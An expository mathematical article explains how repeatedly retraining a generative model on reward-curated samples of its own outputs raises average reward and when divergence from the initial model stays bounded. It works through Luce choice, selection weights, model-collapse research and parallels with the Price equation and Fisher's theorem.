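# Repeated reward-based selection of a model's own outputs: why average reward rises and when divergence from the initial model stays bounded

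## The loop of generating, choosing and retraining

A generative model is a program trained on a large set of examples to produce new text, images or other data. Developers increasingly train these models on the outputs of earlier models, often after a person or another program has selected the better outputs. Repeating this process creates a feedback loop in which each model trains on a selection of its predecessor's outputs. Researchers call the models in this loop "self-consuming" and the selection step "curation". They want to know whether the outputs improve by the selector's standard and how far the models drift from the initial one.

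### Four pictures, one choice

In 2023, people used the image generator Midjourney through a bot on the chat platform Discord. The bot answered each prompt with a grid of four images. A user who liked one of them could send an "upscale" command to get a larger version, according to *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), a study of how people prompt the system. The command also recorded a preference for that image over the other three.

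Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded the public images and prompts from that Discord channel to build *JourneyDB*, a dataset of 4,692,751 images for 1,730,639 distinct prompts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), the central paper on the loop, uses this dataset as its main example. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a "butterfly going to the bathroom", gets four versions and upscales the top left one, and only that picture enters JourneyDB. A model trained on the dataset therefore learns only from the images that users chose.

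Sun and colleagues built JourneyDB to test how well models understand generated images, not to train the next Midjourney, so the dataset does not close the loop by itself. Its pictures do reach later models, though. *Diffusion-Sharpening* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, lists JourneyDB among its data for training and evaluation. The theory describes a simpler case, in which a single model's own chosen outputs train its successor. It also assumes that every set of pictures has exactly one winner, whereas a Midjourney user could dislike all four and upscale none.

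A program can also do the choosing. Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, a collection that includes generated images selected by a reward model, a program trained on human feedback to score pictures.

### Several answers and a reward model

In the language-model version, a reward model replaces the user. The language model samples several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the choice of which answer joins the next training set depends on these scores. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, write the reward as a function of both the input and the output. The input matters because "Paris" can be an excellent answer to one question and useless for another. Each answer is therefore compared only with other answers to the same prompt, and one can apply the theory to each prompt separately, with x standing for a possible answer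 to that prompt.

### The model, the reward and the choice rule

In this theory, a model is a probability distribution over outputs, which gives a probability for everything the model could produce. The theory does not depend on how a neural network computes those probabilities. The initial model is p_0, and the model after t rounds is p_t. The reward r(x) is the score of output x and governs how likely the chooser is to pick it.

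In each comparison the model draws K outputs independently, and the chooser keeps one. K is the comparison size, four in the Midjourney case. Human choices are noisy, and the standard way to describe them is Luce choice, a rule from mathematical psychology:

probability of choosing x_i = e^r(x_i) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Suppose a sharp picture has reward 1 and a blurred one has reward 0. A chooser shown one of each picks the sharp one with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%. If there are three blurred pictures instead of one, the chooser picks the sharp one about 48% of the time and each blurred one about 17%. Adding the same number to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences in reward matter.

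Hard best-of-K removes the noise and always chooses the output with the highest reward, as a program does when it sorts answers by score and keeps the top one. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward by a sharpness factor before applying Luce's formula. As the factor grows, the rule approaches hard best-of-K. With a factor of 5, the sharp picture is chosen over the three blurred ones 98% of the time.

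Sources disagree about which selection rule the original theorems use. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) describes the chooser in the 2024 paper as selecting the winner deterministically, but the formula in the 2024 paper is Luce choice, which is probabilistic.

### Retraining on the winners

The next model is trained by maximum likelihood, which means finding the distribution that maximises the average logarithm of the probability of the training examples. Suppose 60 of 100 training pictures are sharp, and let q be the model's probability of producing a sharp one. The quantity to maximise is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which equals −0.693 at q = 0.5, −0.673 at q = 0.6 and −0.696 at q = 0.7. The peak is at exactly 0.6, so maximum likelihood, carried out perfectly, copies the proportions of the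 training data.

The retraining step uses neither the reward values nor the rejected outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the better-known way to fit a model to preferences, trains the model directly to score higher on a reward model. Ferbach and colleagues stress that in the loop, preferences affect the model only through what is in its training data.

That make-up comes in two forms. In the pure loop the next model trains on chosen outputs only. In the mixed loop every round also includes a fixed share of reference data, which are either real data or samples from the initial model. With p_ref for the distribution of the reference data and s for the synthetic share, the fraction of training data that are chosen outputs, a perfect fit gives

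p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − s) p_ref(x) + s p_t(x) H(x)

Here H(x) is the selection weight, the factor by which one round of choice multiplies the probability of x. The pure loop is the case s = 1.

Suppose the initial model produces sharp pictures (reward 1) and blurred pictures (reward 0) equally often, and K = 2. A quarter of the pairs contain two sharp pictures. Half contain one of each, and the sharp picture is chosen in 73% of those pairs. About 62% of the kept pictures are therefore sharp, and in the pure loop the next model produces sharp pictures at that same rate. In a mixed loop that takes half its training data from the initial model, the rate is 56%.

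The main papers write the synthetic share in different ways, and a reader who moves between them has to convert.

| Work | Symbol and meaning | Synthetic share s | Value when s = 1/2 | Value in the pure loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferbach and colleagues | λ, amount of chosen data per unit of reference data | λ/(1 + λ) | 1 | infinite |
| Zhao and colleagues | α, share of reference data | 1 − α | 1/2 | 0 |
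| Wei and colleagues | η, share of chosen data | η | 1/2 | 1 |

The λ in the first row is a ratio and can exceed 1.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

To measure the distance between two models, the theory mostly uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q it is

D_KL(p || q) = sum over all x of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The model with q = 0.5 above fell short of the best possible fit by 0.020, which is the KL divergence from the training data to the model.

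The divergence between two distributions depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If an initial model produces sharp and blurred pictures equally often, and a later model produces 90% sharp ones, the divergence of the later model from the initial one differs from the divergence of the initial model from the later one.

- D_KL(p_t || p_0) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats.
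- D_KL(p_0 || p_t) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats.

If the later model stops producing blurred pictures altogether, D_KL(p_t || p_0) is log 2, or 0.693 nats, while D_KL(p_0 || p_t) is infinite. D_KL(p_t || p_0) averages over what the later model produces, so an output that has vanished adds nothing to the sum. D_KL(p_0 || p_t) averages over what the initial model produced, so a single lost output makes it infinite.

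"Divergence from the initial model" means D_KL(p_t || p_0), with the arguments in the same order as in the usual RLHF penalty. A small divergence does not guarantee varied outputs. In the example, the model no longer produces half of what the initial model produced, yet the divergence is only 0.69 nats.

### Loops without a chooser

Most earlier research left out the choosing step, so each model trained on a plain sample of its predecessor's outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe how this can lead to "model collapse", in which rare outputs disappear first and the model later settles on a narrow distribution that hardly resembles the original. They attribute the collapse to errors that compound over the generations and come from three sources, namely finite training sets, networks that may be unable to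 represent the right distribution, and imperfect training procedures.

Finite training sets alone can make a model lose some kinds of output. Suppose a certain kind of picture makes up one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and its successor is trained on 1,000 samples from that model. The chance that the training set contains no such picture is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it contains none, a successor that fits the set exactly will never produce one, and neither will any later model.

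The main dispute became how much real data is needed to prevent this. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that the loop stays near the best achievable model if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. In their tests on images of faces, an equal mix of real and synthetic data gave about the same quality as real data alone, while retraining on only synthetic data degraded the images. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, finding that a fixed set of real images only delayed the loss of quality or diversity, and that stability required enough fresh real images in every generation.

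In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Test error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero.

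Part of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of it in 28 papers for *Position*, their critique of the whole debate. Schaeffer is not a neutral party, having co-written the study of accumulating data, but the count helps explain the conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded over the generations. A model can meet that criterion and still do worse than one trained on real data alone, which is the comparison in *Strong Model Collapse*.

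The closest forerunner of the selection theory is an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, who biased their image models towards typical, high-quality samples to imitate how people cherry-pick outputs. The bias preserved quality, but diversity fell faster than without it.

Ferbach and colleagues included the chooser in their mathematical model of the loop. Without a chooser, a pure loop with unlimited samples and a perfect fit does not change the model, because the training data have exactly the distribution p_t and so p_{t+1} equals p_t. Every collapse described so far is an accumulation of errors. With a chooser, the model changes even without errors, as in the example above, where the share of sharp pictures rose from 50% to 62%.

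### Two theorems and what they assume

Ferbach and colleagues prove that in the pure loop, the average of e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward for output x, rises in every round as long as the model still produces outputs with different rewards. It approaches e raised to the highest reward the initial model can reach. This average gives extra weight to high rewards, and the result requires that the reward have an upper limit.

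The bound on divergence applies to the mixed loop. If the loop starts at the reference distribution (p_0 = p_ref) and the synthetic share is below 1/K, then D_KL(p_t || p_0) stays under a fixed ceiling for any number of rounds. For a service that shows four pictures (K = 4), chosen pictures must make up less than a quarter of the training data. Above that share, the theorem gives no ceiling, but it doesn't prove that the divergence grows without limit. The reward result is also weaker than in the pure loop. Average reward stays above its starting value by a definite margin, but there is no proof that it rises every round, so the results for the two loops don't together show that reward keeps rising while the model stays close to its starting point.

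Both theorems make the idealised assumption that samples are unlimited, so the kept outputs reflect the chooser's preferences without sampling error. In their experiment on small photographs, by contrast, Ferbach and colleagues kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images per round. The theorems also assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Together, these two assumptions remove all the errors that Shumailov and colleagues hold responsible for collapse.

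The remaining idealisation is that a single correct reward applies to every user and never changes. In later work, Zhao and colleagues allow choosers to disagree, and Wei and colleagues let users' tastes drift towards the typical features of the newest model's outputs.

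## How one round of choice reweights the model's outputs

In the pure loop, one round of choice and retraining gives p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) H(x), where H(x) is the selection weight. Ferbach and colleagues derive this formula using one argument about training and another about the choice.

### Why training copies the chosen outputs

Let c(x) be the probability that the chooser's pick is x. With unlimited samples, c is also the distribution of the training data. For a candidate model q, the average log-probability that maximum likelihood maximises splits into two parts:

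sum of c(x) log q(x) = sum of c(x) log c(x) − D_KL(c || q)

The first part on the right does not depend on q, so all that training can do is reduce the divergence D_KL(c || q). Gibbs' inequality, the rule that this divergence is never negative, follows from the fact that log u is at most u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = q(x)/c(x) and summing over the outputs that the chooser can pick gives

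−D_KL(c || q) = sum of c(x) log(q(x)/c(x)) ≤ sum of (q(x) − c(x)) ≤ 0

Equality holds only if q = c, so the best fit is p_{t+1} = c. The same argument applies in the mixed loop, with the blend of chosen outputs and reference data in place of c.

The split into two parts fails if the first part is infinite, which can happen with a continuous range of possible outputs but not with finitely many. A model's entropy is the first part, computed for that model, with its sign reversed. To rule out the infinite case, Zhao and colleagues assume that the initial model has finite entropy, and they prove that every later model then does too. Ferbach and colleagues use the result without stating this assumption.

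### The chance of winning a comparison

The output x can be chosen in any of the K positions in a comparison. It appears in the first position with probability p_t(x). The other K − 1 outputs, y_1, …, y_{K−1}, are then independent draws from p_t, and Luce's formula gives the probability that x is chosen over them.

The positions are interchangeable, so x is equally likely to win from each of them. The chooser picks only one output, so these K probabilities simply add up:

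c(x) = K × p_t(x) × E[e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y_1) + … + e^r(y_{K−1}))]

Here E is the average over all possible sets of rivals. Since p_{t+1} = c, dividing by p_t(x) gives the selection weight:

H(x) = E[K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y_1) + … + e^r(y_{K−1}))]

A chooser who picked at random would take each displayed output with probability 1/K. The selection weight H(x) is therefore the ratio of x's chance of winning to its chance under random choice. A weight of 1.45 means that x wins 45% more often than it would if the choice were random.

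Soft best-of-n sampling, a method for already trained language models, leads to the same formula. It draws n answers to a prompt and picks one by Luce's rule. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) derives the distribution of the picked answer. Each selection affects only one answer and leaves the model unchanged.

### A model with two outputs

A model with only two possible outputs illustrates most of the theory. The good output has e^r = 3 and the bad one has e^r = 1. The initial model produces the good one with probability p = 0.1.

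With K = 2, the good output meets another good one with probability p. Its chance of winning is then 1/2, which contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the average. It meets a bad one with probability 1 − p and wins with probability 3/4, which contributes 1.5. Its selection weight is p + 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5 − p/2. The same calculation for the bad output gives 1 − p/2. Multiplying the good output's probability by its selection weight gives the update

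p' = p + p(1 − p)/2

The probability p of the good output rises from 0.1 to 0.145, then to 0.207 and 0.289. The gain in each round depends on p(1 − p), so it is small when either output is rare, because most pairs then contain two identical outputs and the chooser's preference makes no difference.

### Properties of the selection weight

The average of H over the model's outputs is always 1, because it is the sum of the products p_t(x) H(x), which are the probabilities of the chosen output. An output can therefore gain probability only if at least one other loses some. In the example, the average is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.

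The output x enters the formula only through its reward. Two outputs with the same reward therefore have the same selection weight, and in the pure loop the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If a model produces twice as many cat pictures as dog pictures, all with the same reward, the ratio is still two to one after a hundred rounds. For the same reason, the "good output" in the example can stand for a group of equally good outputs.

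H also increases with the reward. For a fixed set of rivals whose e^r values sum to S, the fraction e^r(x)/(e^r(x) + S) grows as r(x) grows, and averaging over sets of rivals preserves the order. Wei and colleagues, who assume that rewards stay within fixed limits, also prove a minimum size for the effect. Let R be the largest possible ratio between the e^r values of two outputs. If the rewards of two outputs differ by at least d, then

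H(worse) / H(better) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−d)) (K − 1) / (R + K − 1)

In the example R = 3, e^(−d) = 1/3 and K = 2, so the right-hand side is 5/6. The odds of the good output (its probability divided by that of the bad one) therefore grow by a factor of at least 1.2 in every round, whatever the current model. The actual factor is (3 − p)/(2 − p), which lies between 1.5 and 2.

H(x) is always below K because the fraction inside the average is below 1, so one round can at most double an output's probability with K = 2 and at most quadruple it with K = 4. If rewards have a lower limit, H(x) also cannot exceed e^r(x) divided by the lowest e^r, whatever the value of K. In the example, this second upper limit is 3.

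An output's selection weight depends on which outputs it is likely to be compared with, so it changes from round to round even if the rewards stay fixed. With K = 2, the good output's weight is 1.45 when its probability is 0.1, but only 1.05 when its probability is 0.9, because it is then compared mostly with copies of itself. The bad output's weight also falls, from 0.95 to 0.55. The average weight stays at 1 because the output with the higher weight now has more of the probability.

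### Comparing an unlimited number of outputs

The formula becomes much simpler as K grows. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by K gives

H(x) = E[e^r(x) / (e^r(x)/K + (e^r(y_1) + … + e^r(y_{K−1}))/K)]

The term e^r(x)/K shrinks to zero. By the law of large numbers, the remaining part of the denominator approaches E[e^r], the average of e^r over the model's outputs. In the limit,

H(x) = e^r(x) / E[e^r]

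Ferbach and colleagues state this limit as a lemma, but their proof doesn't address rare sets of rivals with very low rewards. H averages the fraction over all sets of rivals, and in these rare cases the fraction can be almost as large as K. Wei and colleagues handle this by assuming bounded rewards, and Zhao and colleagues by assuming that both e^r and e^(−r) have finite averages. The lemma also holds under Ferbach and colleagues' only condition, that e^r has a finite average. The chance that the rivals' average e^r falls below half its expected value shrinks exponentially with K, so these cases contribute less and less to H even if the fraction is almost K in each.

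One round with unlimited K thus multiplies every probability by e^r(x) and rescales the results to sum to 1, an operation called an exponential tilt. Among all distributions q, the tilted one maximises E_q[r] − D_KL(q || p_t), the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. RLHF maximises an objective of the same form, a connection Ferbach and colleagues call surprising because the retraining step never uses the rewards.

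In the example, E[e^r] is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the good output has a selection weight of 3/1.2 = 2.5. Its odds triple each round, from 1:9 to 3:9, 9:9 and then 27:9, and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.75.

Even with unlimited K, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "optimal curation", the chooser can still often pick bad outputs. Suppose the chooser sees 1,000 outputs from the initial model, about 100 of them good. If the good ones have a total weight of 300 in Luce's formula and the bad ones have 900, the chooser picks a bad output 75% of the time. A larger K removes the luck of which rivals appear, but not the noise in the chooser's judgement.

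Hard best-of-K has no such noise. With K = 2, the chooser keeps a bad output only if both outputs are bad, so each round squares the bad output's share, which falls over three rounds from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.656 and 0.430. The table gives the probability of the good output under all three rules.

| Choice rule | H of the good output in round 1 | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
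| Luce choice, K = 2 | 1.45 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.207 | 0.289 |
| Hard best-of-2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.344 | 0.570 |
| Luce choice, unlimited K | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Hard best-of-2 starts more slowly than Luce choice with unlimited K but overtakes it in the fifth round, at 0.966 against 0.964. Under hard choice only the order of the rewards matters, so raising the good output's e^r from 3 to 300 would leave the hard best-of-2 row unchanged but lift the first-round result for unlimited K from 0.25 to 0.97. If the chooser breaks ties at random, the selection weight under hard choice still averages 1, never exceeds K and never falls as the reward rises.

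### How other traits change

Selection by reward also changes traits that the chooser does not care about. Let g(x) be any numerical trait of an output, such as the brightness of a picture or the length of an answer. After one round of the pure loop its mean is the sum of p_t(x) H(x) g(x), which is E[gH]. Since E[H] = 1, the old mean E[g] equals E[g] E[H], and the change is

E[gH] − E[g] E[H] = Cov(g, H)

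The covariance Cov(g, H) is positive if outputs with a high g tend to have a high selection weight, and negative if they tend to have a low one. The identity holds for every trait with a finite mean. Zhao and colleagues apply it to g = e^r to study how the average reward changes.

Suppose 60% of the good pictures in the example show a blue sky, but only 20% of the bad ones do. The initial model produces a blue sky 24% of the time. After one round, this rises to 25.8% with K = 2 and 30% with unlimited K, even though the sky has no effect on the reward.

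Evolutionary biologists know this identity as part of the Price equation. In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) showed that selection changes the frequency of a gene by Cov(z, q)/z̄, where z is an individual's number of offspring, z̄ is the average of z, and q is the frequency of the gene within that individual. The loop with unlimited K follows the same formula, with e^r in place of z and g in place of q, so the mean of g changes by Cov(e^r, g)/E[e^r].

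Price also pointed to uses outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ, and the course does not change anyone's IQ, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who pass. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, started from the same covariance to write natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent in a common form.

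The full Price equation has a further term, because offspring can differ from their parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it as

change in the mean of g = Cov(w, g) + E[w Δg]

Here w is relative fitness, the factor by which a parent's share of the population grows, and Δg is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent. Like H, w averages 1. Gardner calls the covariance "selection" and the other term "transmission". In the loop, the current model's outputs are the parents, and the next model's copies of them are the offspring. If the next model fits its training data perfectly, the copies are exact, so Δg is zero and only the selection term remains. If each model made its pictures slightly blurrier than its training data, the transmission term would no longer be zero.

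In the loop, the Price equation can predict how a trait will change, because Luce's rule gives H from the rewards and the current model before the round begins. The predicted change is Cov(g, H). The equation itself holds by definition, since w is the observed growth of each parent's share, and some critics consider it empty. Gardner recounts that van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself but values it as a general definition of selection.

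The pure loop with a perfect fit has no equivalent of mutation, which gives biological populations new variants. If p_t(x) = 0, then p_t(x) H(x) = 0, however high the reward of x. The pure loop can therefore never produce anything better than the best output the initial model could produce, although reference data that contain a missing output can introduce it. A rare output can become common, but because H is at most K, its probability after t rounds is at most K^t times its initial probability. With K = 4, an output that starts at one in a billion needs at least 15 rounds to reach a probability of one half.

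## Why average reward rises

Ferbach and colleagues show in Lemma 2.2 that average reward rises in the pure loop, and they give a minimum size for the gain. They measure reward by the average of e^r(x), not of r(x) itself.

### The gain from one round

Write w_i for e^r(x_i), the weight of the i-th output in a comparison. The chooser picks that output with probability w_i/(w_1 + … + w_K), so the average weight of the pick from a given set is

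(w_1² + … + w_K²) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

A chooser who picked at random would get the plain average, (w_1 + … + w_K)/K. The difference between the two is

(sum over all pairs i < j of (w_i − w_j)²) / (K (w_1 + … + w_K))

This is positive if the rewards in the set differ and zero if they are all equal. Random picks would leave the model's average unchanged, so one round raises E[e^r] by the average of this expression over all the sets the model could produce.

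A simpler lower bound follows from two facts. Let r* be the highest reward the initial model can reach. No weight exceeds e^(r*), so the sum of the weights is at most K e^(r*). Each set also contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. Putting these together gives

E_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] ≥ E_{p_t}[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_{p_t}(e^r) / e^(r*)

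A reader who checks this against the original proof will find several inequality signs printed the wrong way round, but the result is correct.

The earlier model has two outputs, a good one with e^r = 3 and probability 0.1 and a bad one with e^r = 1. The average of e^r is 1.2 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36. With K = 2, the bound guarantees a gain of 1/2 × 0.36/3 = 0.06, raising the average to 1.26. The true gain comes from the 18% of pairs that contain one output of each kind. Selection raises the average of e^r in those pairs by (3 − 1)²/(2 × 4) = 0.5, so the overall gain is 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 and the average reaches 1.29. The bound is lower because it treats the weights in every pair as if they added up to 6, when those in a mixed pair add up to 4.

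Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add an upper bound on the gain, which uses the lowest possible e^r instead of the highest. In the example, the gain is at most 0.18.

With unlimited K, the gain is exactly Var(e^r)/E[e^r]. Zhao and colleagues state this as a lower bound in their Lemma 4.2, but their proof shows equality. In the example, the gain is 0.36/1.2 = 0.3, so the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5. Reinforcement learning researchers already had a similar result. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) covers an algorithm that multiplies the probability of each action by its expected return and then rescales the probabilities. The paper proves that the algorithm improves the average return at every step and relates the improvement to the variance of the return. If each episode consists of a single action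 and the return is e^r, this algorithm is the loop with unlimited K.

Average reward can rise even when the model does not fit every batch exactly. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyzes a model that takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each batch of its own reward-weighted outputs. In this setting, if the learning rate times the largest reward is below 4, the average reward never falls from one batch to the next, and the probability of the best action approaches 1.

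### From average e^r to average r

One model can have a higher average of e^r than another but a lower average reward. Suppose one model always produces outputs with reward 1, and another produces reward 2 half the time and reward −1 the other half. The second model has the higher average of e^r, 3.88 against 2.72, but the lower average reward, 0.5 against 1. This happens because the exponential gives so much weight to the best outputs that they can raise the average of e^r even when lower rewards on other outputs reduce the average reward.

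The loop cannot make this kind of trade. Lemma A.2 of Ferbach and colleagues, which they use only as a step in a longer proof, shows that the probability of exceeding any given reward threshold never falls. Suppose k of the K outputs in a comparison are above the threshold. Let a be the average weight of those k outputs and b the average weight of the rest. The chooser picks an output above the threshold with probability

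k a / (k a + (K − k) b)

Since a is at least as large as b, this probability is at least k/K, the probability under random choice. Averaged over all comparisons, k/K is the current model's probability of exceeding the threshold, so the next model's probability is at least as high.

Average reward rises as a consequence. If the possible rewards are v_1 < v_2 < … < v_n, the average reward equals

v_1 + (v_2 − v_1) P(r ≥ v_2) + … + (v_n − v_{n−1}) P(r ≥ v_n)

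None of these probabilities can fall, so the average cannot fall either. The same holds for the average of any other increasing function of the reward, including e^r. In the two-output example, the average of r rises from 0.110 to 0.159 in the first round with K = 2. The change equals Cov(r, H) by the covariance identity.

The threshold argument also applies to hard best-of-K. If the reward of a single output exceeds a threshold with probability q, the highest reward among K outputs exceeds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, which is at least q.

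This explains a result in Ferbach and colleagues' ten-round experiment, which started from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their graphs plot the average of r rather than of e^r, and it rose throughout, which does not follow from Lemma 2.2 alone.

### How the gains change over time

The variance in the lower bound changes as the model changes. The table follows a model with three outputs, whose values of e^r are 1, 2 and 4, under Luce choice with unlimited K.

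| Round | P(e^r = 1) | P(e^r = 2) | P(e^r = 4) | Average of e^r | Variance of e^r | Average of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1.12 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.161 | 0.036 | 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.254 | 0.113 | 1.59 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 0.319 | 0.283 | 2.17 | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.184 | 0.294 | 0.522 | 2.86 | 1.53 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.205 | 0.730 | 3.40 | 1.04 | 1.15 |

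The middle output gains probability for three rounds, while most of the other samples are worse, and then loses probability to the best output. The probability of an output at least as good as the middle one still rises in every round, as it must by the threshold argument. The variance of the reward grows until round 4 because probability is becoming more evenly split between good and bad outputs. After that the variance shrinks, and the gains in average reward shrink with it.

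The variance must eventually vanish because the average of e^r cannot exceed e^(r*). All the gains together are therefore at most e^(r*) minus the starting average. Since each gain is at least a fixed multiple of the variance in that round, the variances over all rounds have a finite sum:

sum over all rounds of Var(e^r) ≤ (K/(K − 1)) e^(r*) (e^(r*) − E_{p_0}[e^r])

For the two-output example with K = 2, this limit is 10.8. The variances actually sum to 7.2, because each gain in average reward is exactly a quarter of the variance and the gains total 1.8.

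Rewards can become equal without becoming high, so a vanishing variance does not prove that the average of e^r approaches its maximum, e^(r*). Ferbach and colleagues prove this by combining the lower bound with the threshold argument. Let h be a small positive number, and let δ be the initial model's probability of producing an output with e^r within h of the maximum. The probability of producing such outputs never falls below δ in later rounds. While the average of e^r is more than 2h below the maximum, these outputs are at least h above the average, so the variance is at least δh². Each such round therefore raises the average by at least ((K − 1)/K) δh²/e^(r*). Because the average cannot exceed the maximum, there can be only finitely many such rounds. This holds for any positive h, however small, so the average must approach the maximum.

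This argument gives only a loose bound on speed. For the two-output example with K = 2, it guarantees that the average of e^r passes 2 within 193 rounds, but the average passes 2 in round 5. The minimum growth in odds from Wei and colleagues, a factor of 1.2 per round in this example, guarantees it within 13 rounds. Their result gives a convergence rate only if there is a gap between the highest reward and the next one. If rewards form a continuous range, outputs just below the top are almost as likely to win as those at the top.

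### Where the loop stops

The loop leaves a model unchanged exactly when all the model's outputs have the same reward. Equal rewards make every selection weight 1, so the model stays the same. If the rewards differ, some comparisons include outputs with different rewards, so the average of e^r rises, which means the model has changed. Ferbach and colleagues prove this in their Lemma A.3, and Wei and colleagues also prove it for a finite set of outputs.

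The shared reward can be low. A model that produces only blurred pictures will keep producing them, because the chooser has nothing else to pick. But this state is fragile. In the two-output example with K = 2, if a good output has a probability of one in a thousand, that probability grows by almost 50% per round at first.

The top reward level is the set of outputs with the highest reward, r*, and its mass m is the probability that the initial model gives to this set. Outputs in the set keep their relative proportions, as equally rewarded outputs always do in the pure loop. If m > 0, the loop converges to the initial model restricted to the top level, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 (Theorem 2.1). For example, if 3% of the initial model's pictures are mountains with the top reward, 1% are lakes with the top reward, and everything else scores lower, the model ends up with 75%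 mountains and 25% lakes.

If p_* denotes this limit, then D_KL(p_* || p_t) goes to zero by the theorem. Top-level outputs already have the same relative probabilities under p_t as under p_*, so this divergence equals −log P_t(r = r*), where P_t(r = r*) is the probability that the model after t rounds produces a top-level output. The reverse divergence, D_KL(p_t || p_*), is infinite in every round because under Luce choice lower-reward outputs, which have zero probability under p_*, always keep some probability under p_t.

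It remains to show that P_t(r = r*) approaches 1. If there are only finitely many reward levels, this follows from the average of e^r approaching its maximum. Otherwise, outputs just below the top could in principle keep some of the probability, since they barely lower the average. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by bounding how much any output's probability can grow. The top-level outputs start with total probability m, which can grow by a factor of at most 1/m because it can't exceed 1. No other output's probability can grow by a larger factor, because top-level outputs have the largest selection weight in every round. A narrow band of rewards just below the top starts with very little probability, so it can never have more than 1/m times that amount. The probability below the band approaches 0 because the average approaches its maximum.

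They also use the top level's growth to prove that the average reward approaches its maximum. The growth factors of the top-level outputs over all rounds multiply to at most 1/m, so each round's factor must approach 1 as the rounds continue. That can happen only if nearly all the rivals are as good as the top-level outputs. This proof, part of their Lemma 4.1, still works when random noise is added to the choosers' rewards, provided the noise has the same distribution for every output. In that setting they prove that the average never falls, but they have no bound in terms of the variance for finite K.

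### Which result needs which assumption

The result that the average of e^r never falls requires only that this average be finite. Ferbach and colleagues prove it separately as Lemma A.1, using Jensen's inequality, although it also follows from the formula with squared differences. The minimum gain and the convergence of the average to e^(r*) require the reward to have an upper limit. Ferbach and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for images, because a continuous reward on a closed and bounded set of pixel values has a maximum.

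Convergence to p_* also requires the mass m to be positive. Suppose the initial model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no single value has positive probability. After t rounds with unlimited K, the density at reward r is proportional to e^(tr). The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.90 after 10 rounds and 0.99 after 100, approaching the maximum of 1. But a reward of exactly 1 has probability zero in every round, so p_*, the initial model restricted to outputs with that reward, is undefined. The rewards instead concentrate in an ever narrower range just below 1.

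In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters and rewarded closeness to the centre of one of them. All points within a distance of 1 from that centre received the same top reward. The top reward therefore had positive probability, so the theory predicts that points will spread out within that circle instead of collapsing onto its centre.

### Fisher's theorem

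In evolutionary biology, R. A. Fisher stated a similar result in 1930, that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. When generations are separate and the environment is fixed, the change in mean fitness per generation is the variance in fitness divided by the mean, as in one of the models in *Maternal-Offspring Interactions*. Replacing fitness with e^r gives the gain of the loop with unlimited K. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (2021) is an even closer match because it writes the fitness of type x as e^k(x).

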